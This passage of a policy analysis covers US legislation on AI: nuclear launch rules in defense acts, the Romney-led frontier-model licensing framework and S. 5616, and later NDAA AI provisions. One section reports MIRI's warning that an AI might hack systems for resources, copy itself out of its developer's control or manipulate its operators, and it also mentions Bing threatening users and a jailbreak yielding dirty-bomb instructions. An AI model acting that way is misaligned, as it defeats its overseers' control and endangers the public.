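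Some supporters made the provision sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described it as a statement that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control," a phrase that does not appear in section 1638. The advocacy group Encode says it helped develop the provision, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* called section 1638 the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. But the executive branch already had such a policy, which helps explain why the provision passed.

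### Why members could agree on it

Members who voted for section 1638 were asking the military to do what it said it already did. The 2023 bill had quoted the existing policy in its findings. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, had recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." In November 2024, a month before the NDAA became law, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

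The measure also applied only to the government and cost companies nothing, so they had little reason to lobby against it. It fell clearly within the jurisdiction of the armed services committees.

Even on nuclear launch decisions, members agreed more readily on the principle of human control than on a binding rule. The spending ban had no Republican support in the Senate and never got out of committee in the House. The version that passed had no ban, and its first paragraph endorsed wider military use of AI.

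### The ban returns in 2026

Congress does not seem to have added anything important on the subject the following year. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) review of the fiscal 2026 act, discusses missiles, bombers and a new warhead program but mentions no rule on AI.

Congress took up the ban again in 2026, after Pentagon policy had changed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The dispute with Anthropic followed. When vendors must accept every lawful use, legal limits matter much more, and a policy that AI "should not compromise" safeguards prohibits very little.

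In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argued that the launch decision should rest "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines." On June 8, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, introduced their own bill on military AI. The Republican majority largely accepted it into the draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which the Armed Services Committee approved on June 10.

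Liang describes the committee's text as a categorical ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the measure essentially bans using the technology to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." If that condition also covers nuclear launches, the ban is not categorical, and an AI system could take part in the launch decision as long as the Pentagon considered the human role appropriate.

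The committee's Republicans had reasons to agree. The text largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to make the most of them. Vice President JD Vance had also called for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions, as the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reminded the armed services committees in a letter that June. Slotkin told the news site NOTUS that inclusion in the base text, the draft a committee starts from, meant the parties agreed: "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing."

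Slotkin then voted against the bill in committee. In her *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), she objected to $1.15 trillion in Pentagon funding and to the bill's failure to address the war in Iran, but she listed the AI guardrails among her achievements.

According to Liang, the House committee told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and AI, but its text was less detailed than the Senate's and deferred more to the department. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails. Until the two chambers agree on a final text, section 1638 remains the main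 law on the subject.

### What human control requires

Critics of these measures can agree that a human should make the final decision and still think the rules miss the main danger, which is AI's influence on the advice the president receives. A president deciding whether to launch would rely on information from other people and machines. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, officers judge whether the attack is real, and advisers present options. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose. If an AI system combined the sensor data, rated an attack as 98 percent likely and ranked the possible responses, the president would still make the decision but would have little time or means to question the advice.

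Neither the 2023 bill nor section 1638 would clearly prevent this. The bill covered autonomous weapons, not advisory systems. Section 1638 protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, which comes after the warning and advice. It also supports using AI in early warning networks.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defense command and caused a false alarm, with screens showing a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, without relying on the faulty display, and found no sign of missiles. If an AI system becomes the only practical way to read the sensors, officers will lose that check, and the human in the loop may have nothing to compare with the system's answer.

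Defenders of AI in early warning can also cite the 1979 false alarm, which involved ordinary computers and human error. Better software might have caught the mistake sooner, giving a president more time. This is a good argument for using AI as an additional check but a weaker one for relying on AI alone, because nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test such a system. Exercises and simulations can show how it handles situations their designers imagined, but they are a poor guide to how it would handle the unusual events that cause false alarms.

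The Pentagon's 2022 posture review promised human involvement in "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. Another reply is that this policy already deals with the problem. It is broader than anything Congress has enacted, and section 1638 left out the part about informing, but an administration can replace a posture review without a vote in Congress.

A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, comes closer to answering the objection (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). It would have the Pentagon treat any AI use relating to nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application, along with decision support in time-sensitive operations. This would cover advisory systems without banning all of them. A total ban would be hard to do sensibly, since early warning has relied on computers for decades. Liang notes that Gillibrand's bill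 would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, as the 2023 bill would have done for autonomous weapons outside human control, while the Senate committee's text has no such ban. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), no other member had joined her when she announced the bill in June, though she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

Another objection is that the launch ban is unnecessary because the Pentagon does not want to hand over the decision. But some strategists have wanted something close to that. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that faster enemy missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system based on AI. The usual reply is that American missile submarines could survive a first strike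 and retaliate later, so a president does not have to decide in minutes or give the decision to a machine. A law would also be harder to reverse than a policy, and it might help American diplomats ask Russia and China for the same commitment, as the AI commission had recommended.

Even under a firm ban, the Pentagon would have to work out what counts as a human decision. Under the 2023 definition, an officer controls a system by controlling its targets and the time, location and manner of its use. The definition does not require the officer to understand why the system chose a target, or to have time to disagree. The Senate committee's text sets more detailed requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice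 of targets. An inspector can test whether a system meets these requirements, but the tests would not show whether a president with five minutes to decide could reasonably reject the system's advice.

The Pentagon could also change its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment." The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not clearly define the phrase, and on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive. The 2023 bill defined an autonomous weapons system by reference to the directive as it stood on the day of the bill's enactment, so that a later rewrite of that definition could not narrow the ban.

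## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework and the bill that followed

On April 16, 2024, four senators proposed requiring companies to get a federal license before releasing the most powerful AI models, with licensing decisions based only on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. They sent a three-page letter with a two-page framework attached (U.S. Senate, 2024) to Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were then writing their roadmap.

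Blumenthal and Hawley had also wanted licenses, to prevent a long list of harms. Romney's group wanted to put a similar burden on developers but justified it almost entirely by weapons risk. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, called the framework the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future AI models. Romney's own worries were broader. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he put himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

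### The case in the letter

The senators began their letter by saying that experts had warned about disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy, that others feared for elections and jobs, and that solutions to these problems would be important. They then asked that any comprehensive law also guard against catastrophic risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The rest of the letter is about those four risks. Near the end, they described their plan as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of," proposals on other risks.

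The senators did not explain why they limited the framework to four risks. One likely reason is political, since the parties disagree about what counts as disinformation or bias and whether the government should police either, but agree that terrorists should not have pathogens. A short list also makes it easier to specify what a developer has to test for.

The senators relied mostly on the national security agencies for evidence of the threat. They cited the Defense Department's 2023 review of biodefense, the intelligence agencies' threat assessment for that year and the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They added remarks by the deputy energy secretary, the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center. They listed the State Department too, though the report they cited came from its advisory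 board. They also drew on two Senate hearings from September 2023. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said at one that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Jeff Alstott of RAND testified at the other that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to such risks.

Most of these officials were describing what AI might do one day, and none of the statements the senators quoted measured uplift. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but they thought the greater danger was a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise.

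The research the senators cited included work from Carnegie Mellon, RAND and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. They cited an early RAND report from October 2023 but did not mention the same team's later finding, published almost three months before they wrote, that language models made no significant difference. The omission weakens their evidence more than their proposal, because the rules would have applied only to larger models that developers had not yet built.

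The senators called another study "alarming." In it, Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons analyst, tricked a chatbot into giving instructions for a dirty bomb. Korda noted that the first answers contained information "broadly available online," though further questions brought more precise answers. The senators' framework did not cover dirty bombs, which are radiological weapons, because it was limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

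### How the framework would have worked

The framework would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report such models to the Commerce Department. They wanted the threshold reviewed regularly. It was high for the time. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold.

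The framework's threshold was so high that it would have covered almost no specialized models. Biden's order had a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the senators did not adopt it. ESM3, a leading protein model released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which was ten times the order's biological threshold but only about a hundredth of the framework's.

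The duties applied at each stage, from supplying the hardware to releasing the model. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and know who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would have to notify that body before training a model. During development, they would have to build in safeguards against the four threats and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model.

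Before releasing a model, a developer would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation would cover only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. Licenses would come in tiers, so the developer of a low-risk model could be licensed to publish it for anyone to download and modify, while a riskier model might go only to vetted customers or have limited public use.

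The senators left open who would run the system, and gave Congress four options:

- An interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which brings several departments together to review foreign investments for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the bureau that enforces export controls.
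- The Energy Department, which has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets.
- A new agency, on the grounds that frontier models pose risks that do not fit any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The choice could also affect which committee got the bill. The senators invited comments until May 17 and spent the following months turning the framework into legislation.

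### The AI Safety Review Office

On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Reed, Moran and King cosponsored it, as did Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Hassan had chaired the subcommittee hearing at which Alstott testified, and Romney was the subcommittee's senior Republican.

The bill assigned oversight to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A new under secretary with national security experience would lead the office, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The office would work with eight other agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, and each would lend it at least one employee. The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would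 help the office compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

The office's main task would be to design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. The sponsors' summary, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan), called it a "take-home test." The test would measure whether a model's outputs increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

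This definition of uplift in S. 5616 would leave every covered frontier model out of the comparison, so a developer could not use an earlier dangerous release to justify the next one. Reflection's later comparison of Beam with a rival model had that weakness. The bill's protection was still incomplete, because the baseline could include models below the compute threshold, which were also improving.

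The bill also barred the under secretary from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, and put the same limit on the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Amodei's route from weapons testing to general oversight of AI would therefore have required another law. The office could study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report on them every two years, but it could not require developers to test for them.

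### One model's path through the process

Suppose Congress had passed the bill on the day Romney introduced it. The office would have had to issue its standards, evaluation and regulations by December 2025. In 2026 an imaginary American company, Northfield AI, decides to train a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold.

1. Northfield's data center can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which the bill requires the owner to report its name and the center's location. At full theoretical speed the training would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. At 40 percent of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about three months. The report would tell officials where the computers are, but the bill does not require Northfield to announce the training run.

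2. During development, Northfield follows the office's red-teaming standards, which could cover the choice of training data as well as attempts to draw dangerous answers from the model. It also follows federal cybersecurity standards to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It reports to the office on both.

3. Northfield then takes the test at home. It finds that people with the chatbot do much better on stand-in tasks related to biological weapons than people without a frontier model. The company adds filters to block dangerous requests, tests the chatbot again, and sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to release the model.

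4. The under secretary may leave the matter there. If the office opens a review, it has 90 days to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can demand more material from Northfield. It then has five days to announce the result.

5. The under secretary decides that the filters are too easy to defeat and prohibits the release. Northfield receives an explanation and technical feedback. It can improve the filters and request a second review, or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Each has its own 90-day limit, so a company that used both one after the other could wait about nine months in all.

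Anyone who knowingly released the model despite the prohibition could go to prison for up to 10 years. A company that broke any rule in the bill, including the reporting rules, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. These are heavy penalties, although paying the fine for a short delay in reporting might cost a large developer less than delaying a product.

The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the office's review before releasing a model, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that they would have to give the office its 90-day window. The bill required a test and a notice, banned the release of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, and let the commerce secretary set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, Northfield could arguably have released the chatbot the same day it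 sent its notice. If it had published the weights, a later prohibition could not have retrieved the copies.

The definition of a covered model had a similar flaw, since it required the model to be "accessible to users in the United States." That wording would cover foreign models that Americans can use. Read literally, it could also exclude models that had not yet been released, even though the bill was meant to have models tested before release. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but a company might have argued for it.

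### What changed between April and December

The April document was titled "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks." The December bill, introduced a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, was called an act for "Preserving American Dominance." The sponsors may have chosen the new title for the incoming administration, which Romney mentioned in his statement, though they did not say so. The April letter had already asked that new rules protect the American industry's advantage over foreign adversaries, and better security against theft would serve that aim. But most of the bill was about restraining American developers, which its title did not indicate.

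Romney also shortened his April warning of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large." In December he used nearly the same sentence but ended it at "national security." The bill's findings repeated much of the letter but left out disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy, mentioning only "a broad spectrum of risks." However, the sponsors added radiological weapons to the list of weapons, so it covered Korda's dirty bomb.

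The biggest substantive change was that the bill dropped the license. The framework required a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so a model could not be released if officials did nothing. The bill would have let a developer go ahead unless the under secretary objected. The sponsors' summary promised a "presumption of approval," a phrase that does not appear in the bill, though this default has much the same effect. It would have protected companies from a slow or understaffed office, but it would also have let a dangerous model through if the office was too busy to review it.

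When the bill dropped the license, it also dropped the tiers. It gave the under secretary the power to prohibit a release but no express power to approve one for vetted customers only. This was a loss, because a model too dangerous for the public may still be valuable to a vaccine laboratory. By 2026 Anthropic was recommending much the same distinction between public and vetted access for its most advanced biological capabilities.

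The bill was also weaker on early warning. The framework would have required developers to notify the government before training and hardware sellers to check all large customers. The bill dropped the notice and required checks only on foreign persons, so a domestic group could have rented a great deal of computing power without facing the bill's checks.

### The request to add loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, answered the senators' request for comments. In *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to add risks from the models' own behavior to it.

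They argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without a terrorist's involvement. Developers understand little about how their models work inside, so they can't reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, which Microsoft had not intended. The harm was minor, but a more capable and autonomous system might attack computers to gain resources, copy itself out of its developer's control or manipulate the people running it, even when its user meant well. OpenAI and Anthropic already listed such behavior as a risk in their safety policies.

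If the danger comes from the model itself, testing it just before release is too late, because it could do harm during training or internal use. MIRI therefore asked for tests throughout development. The bill, however, defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model internally without a review for any length of time.

The senators had a reasonable case for leaving out autonomy, and MIRI's letter supports part of it. To test for misuse, experts list dangerous actions and see whether a person with the model can carry them out. To test for autonomy, they have to find everything the model can do, which MIRI called a much harder challenge, and nobody knew how to be sure they had found it all. A license that depended on such a test in 2024 might have been arbitrary. MIRI replied that the difficulty was a reason to do the research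 before models became more capable, but the bill did not specifically order any. In 2025 the Hawley and Blumenthal bill called for the Energy Department to evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, a provision MIRI praised in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

MIRI's other requests also applied to weapons. It wanted the compute threshold to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. It cited research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve four times in the 32 months from April 2024 to December 2026, and a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Such a model would be far below the threshold and would escape the rules.

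MIRI wanted regulators to be able to change the number quickly. The bill only required the commerce secretary to recommend changes at least every two years, and apparently left the decision to Congress, the slowest institution involved.

MIRI also warned against letting companies assess their own work, and asked for outside audits. Having the developer run the tests and officials assess the results was a compromise at best. MIRI pointed out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so regulators should judge a model with published weights as if it had never had that training.

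### Supporters and their reasons

Most of the groups that endorsed the proposals were already working on severe AI risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* said that the framework "would establish serious safeguards against catastrophic AI risks." It also made the plan sound stricter than it was, saying that it would require licenses for training models and for owning large stocks of chips. The senators had proposed a license only for releasing models, with notices and reports for the rest.

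Jason Green-Lowe, in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), argued that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation." He liked that it combined business-friendly features, such as the presumption of approval and the 90-day limit, with prison terms and daily fines. His claim about innovation is doubtful. Most models might have passed without delay, but a company that fought a prohibition through a second review and an appeal could have lost most of a year in a market where rivals release new models every few months.

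Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress." MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, presented it as protection against both misuse and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. But the bill barely covered misalignment. Its definition of red-teaming mentioned "undesirable system behaviors" only in connection with the listed weapons and cyber risks. A cyberattack that an AI system launched unprompted might have counted, but deception of the company's own staff probably would not have.

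### Objections to licensing

Critics, including IBM, mostly opposed AI licensing in general rather than the senators' plan in particular. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, had told one of Schumer's forums that she did not consider AI an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government relations, repeated her position to reporters in June 2024, shortly before as many as 100 of the company's executives went to Washington to discuss AI legislation. IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million the year before lobbying Congress on AI and other subjects.

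One of the two alternatives Padilla offered was openness, because developers around the world who can examine a model may find dangers that a single company would miss. This works well for ordinary software, where a flaw is a mistake that someone can fix, but less well for weapons advice, because the model may be working correctly and the problem is who is using it. Publishing a model also gives malicious users the chance to remove its safeguards.

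The other alternative was liability, under which courts would hold developers and users responsible for the harm they caused. Officials would not have to predict which models were dangerous, and no company could escape responsibility by staying just below a compute threshold. This is a serious argument for most harms, but it is much weaker for a pandemic, because the damages could far exceed what any company could pay and victims would struggle to prove that the pandemic would not have happened without a particular chatbot.

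Free-market critics feared that licensing would reduce competition. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argued that compliance costs keep new companies out, and that Sam Altman could easily recommend licenses because OpenAI was already established and had billions in backing. Romney's group anticipated this objection, and both the letter and the bill called for rules that would not keep new entrants out. Few startups could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations anyway.

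The objection applies better to the bill's definition of a developer, which included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose. If a large company published the weights of a covered model, a five-person startup that adapted it for dentists might have had to run the weapons test and notify the office before selling its version. The bill had no exemption for small companies or minor changes.

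Developers of open models had the most to lose, since the bill expressly counted an open release as deployment and publication is hard to reverse. Meta was the most prominent of these developers. When it released Llama 3 in April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said he would consider not publishing models that significantly helped with biological weapons, as the Center for AI Safety noted. He and the senators agreed that some models might be too dangerous to publish, but the bill would have let the government overrule him.

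### Why the bill died

In June 2024 Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses," particularly before an election. He introduced the bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. The bill expired on January 3, 2025, without a hearing, markup or vote. Romney, who had announced in 2023 that he would not run again, left the Senate.

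He can hardly have expected the bill to pass. He described it as a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration, and the Center for AI Policy immediately acknowledged that it had come too late. Its failure therefore does not show that the Senate rejected the argument about weapons. The only support the bill demonstrates is that of five senators, two of them Republicans, who were willing to sponsor a strong duty on developers.

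Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all remained in the Senate, and any of them could have introduced the same text in January 2025, so the late date does not explain why nobody revived the bill. None of them appears to have reintroduced it by December 2026, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Chris Coons and the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution with a similar name in November 2025, but it is a different measure. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), the resolution affirms the importance of keeping the American lead in AI.

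The bill's prospects had worsened quickly. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the bill's compute threshold. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed heavy regulation of AI, became chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Moran was the only one of the bill's five sponsors on that committee. Moran would have had to persuade Cruz and the Trump White House to accept a new regulator without the help of Romney, who had led the effort. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their own testing program, to be run by the Energy Department.

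The executive branch later restricted some releases without the law Romney wanted. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because it was worried about cyber capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." According to LawAI, a legal research group, administration officials had considered mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

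## Defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2027

Congress let Romney's bill expire, but it legislated on AI through the defense authorization acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, which became law in December 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. None of the three acts appears to require AI developers to test for, report or prevent help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The acts mostly set rules for how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies study, buy and protect AI. A few provisions bind companies, but only those that do business with the government or receive its money, and none of these provisions covers the information a would-be terrorist might get from a model.

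### The 2024 and 2025 acts

President Biden signed the fiscal 2024 act five months after Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, but its main provisions on advanced models addressed the risk that the military would come to depend on AI with hidden flaws. Section 1542 gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer 180 days to develop a "bug bounty," a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, for the foundation models the department was bringing into its operations. Section 1545 gave the same official a year to study the weaknesses of military AI applications. A participant in the bounty program might have discovered that a model gave dangerous advice on pathogens, but the act did not require the developer to take part or to fix anything.

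The fiscal 2025 act contained the statement of policy on nuclear command, along with a pilot program on AI in military biotechnology. It also wrote into law the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), which the agency had set up in 2023.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young proposed a bill more relevant to frontier models, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested companies' models with their consent, including on biology. The bill would have kept that testing voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, and companies and advocacy groups pressed Congress to pass it by the end of the year, but Congress left it out of the defense act.

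### A committee on future AI

The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) put the total at almost three times the previous year's. Many of the provisions are meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

The provision closest to the debate over frontier models is section 1535, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It required the Secretary of Defense to set up the steering committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of each service. It must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's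 findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The section lapses at the end of 2027.

The committee studies AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the thinking people do at work. Its members must forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. They must also propose ways to prevent misuse and ensure that people still make the appropriate decisions, and consider whether humans could override the AI.

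Much of this has more to do with losing control of AI than with weapons risk. The section never mentions chemical or biological weapons, although the committee must analyze how adversaries might use advanced AI, a task broad enough to cover them. The committee has no power over private developers, and quarterly meetings are a slow way to follow a field in which companies release new models every few months. Still, the section requires some of the most senior people in the Pentagon to think about systems that do not exist yet, which Congress has rarely asked of anyone.

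Section 1533, which covers AI the military already has, creates a team drawn from across the department to assess AI models and oversee their use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, takes some credit for the section's survival and says the provision will make evaluation of military AI systematic.

### Security rules for models

Section 1513 comes closest to imposing a duty on AI developers. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as theft and tampering, and put them in its contracts. Only companies that sell AI to the Pentagon will have to meet them. Better security offers some protection against weapons misuse, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But the standards would not prevent a supplier from selling the public a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

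U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also includes that year's Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for the spy agencies and has four sections on AI and six on biotechnology, in separate subtitles. Section 6601, on AI security guidance, comes closest to joining the two subjects. It takes up an idea from the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill of June 2025 that would have had the NSA advise on protecting the most dangerous models from foreign theft. The bill's examples of such models included those that match human experts on CBRN matters. The concern about weapons here is directed at thieves and spies rather than customers. The guidance is advisory, so developers can ignore it.

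The other AI sections concern the agencies' own systems, and one bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from those systems. Several of the biotechnology sections are about China or other foreign adversaries. For example, officials must plan how to share intelligence on adversaries' biotechnology threats and write a strategy for filling gaps in what they know about Chinese investment in American biotechnology. Elsewhere in the same division, Congress ordered a formal intelligence estimate of China's progress in biotechnology.

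Section 6615 concerns the agencies' purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA made in the United States. It is separate from gene synthesis screening, a biosecurity measure in which the seller checks the order and the customer, wherever the material is made.

### Biological data for AI

Section 245 does connect AI with biology, but its purpose is to make AI better at biology. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245 ("Biological data for artificial intelligence")*, the Secretary of Defense has until December 18, 2026, one year after enactment, to set requirements for biological data from research that the department entirely funds. Researchers will have to collect and store qualifying data in a form that AI can use.

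The secretary decides which datasets qualify, using criteria such as their size and sensitivity. The requirements must cover data quality, personal privacy and exceptions, including for data that may affect national security. They must also set tiers of cybersecurity and access control. The secretary must consult the funded researchers so that the requirements are not "overly burdensome."

Biological AI models learn from data like these, so the section could help people design vaccines but could also make models more useful for weapons. To reduce that risk, the Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a large genetic model released in 2025. The access tiers in section 245 would let the Pentagon restrict similar data, but the section does not specifically require it to withhold data on dangerous pathogens.

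### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress enacted the BIOSECURE Act as section 851 of the fiscal 2026 act. It was one of the changes to sourcing restrictions that made the law important for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) advised them to pay close attention.

Section 851 bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern," or hiring a contractor that would use them for the work. Recipients of federal grants and loans face a similar limit. The White House budget office has until December 18, 2026, to publish a list of these companies. The list will include biotechnology firms that the Pentagon has identified as Chinese military companies, and officials can add others with close ties to a foreign adversary's government. The ban takes effect only after officials rewrite the federal contracting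 rules, and it will not apply to some existing contracts for another five years.

The sponsors worried mainly that Chinese companies would gather Americans' genetic data and that American medicine would come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Some supporters also feared that China might use the data for weapons. But the section regulates who may sell gene sequencers and laboratory services to the government and its contractors. It does not affect an American AI company that has no such supplier and receives no federal money.

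| Provision | What it orders | Who must act | Deadline | Companies bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 1542 | Bug bounty for AI models the military uses | Chief digital and AI officer | 180 days after enactment | None |
| Fiscal 2024, section 1545 | Study of weaknesses in military AI | Chief digital and AI officer | One year after enactment | None |
| Fiscal 2026, section 245 | Rules to make biological data usable by AI | Secretary of Defense | December 18, 2026 | None directly, though funded researchers must comply |
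| Fiscal 2026, section 851 | Ban on certain foreign biotechnology suppliers | White House budget office, then all agencies | List by December 18, 2026 | Federal contractors and recipients of grants or loans |
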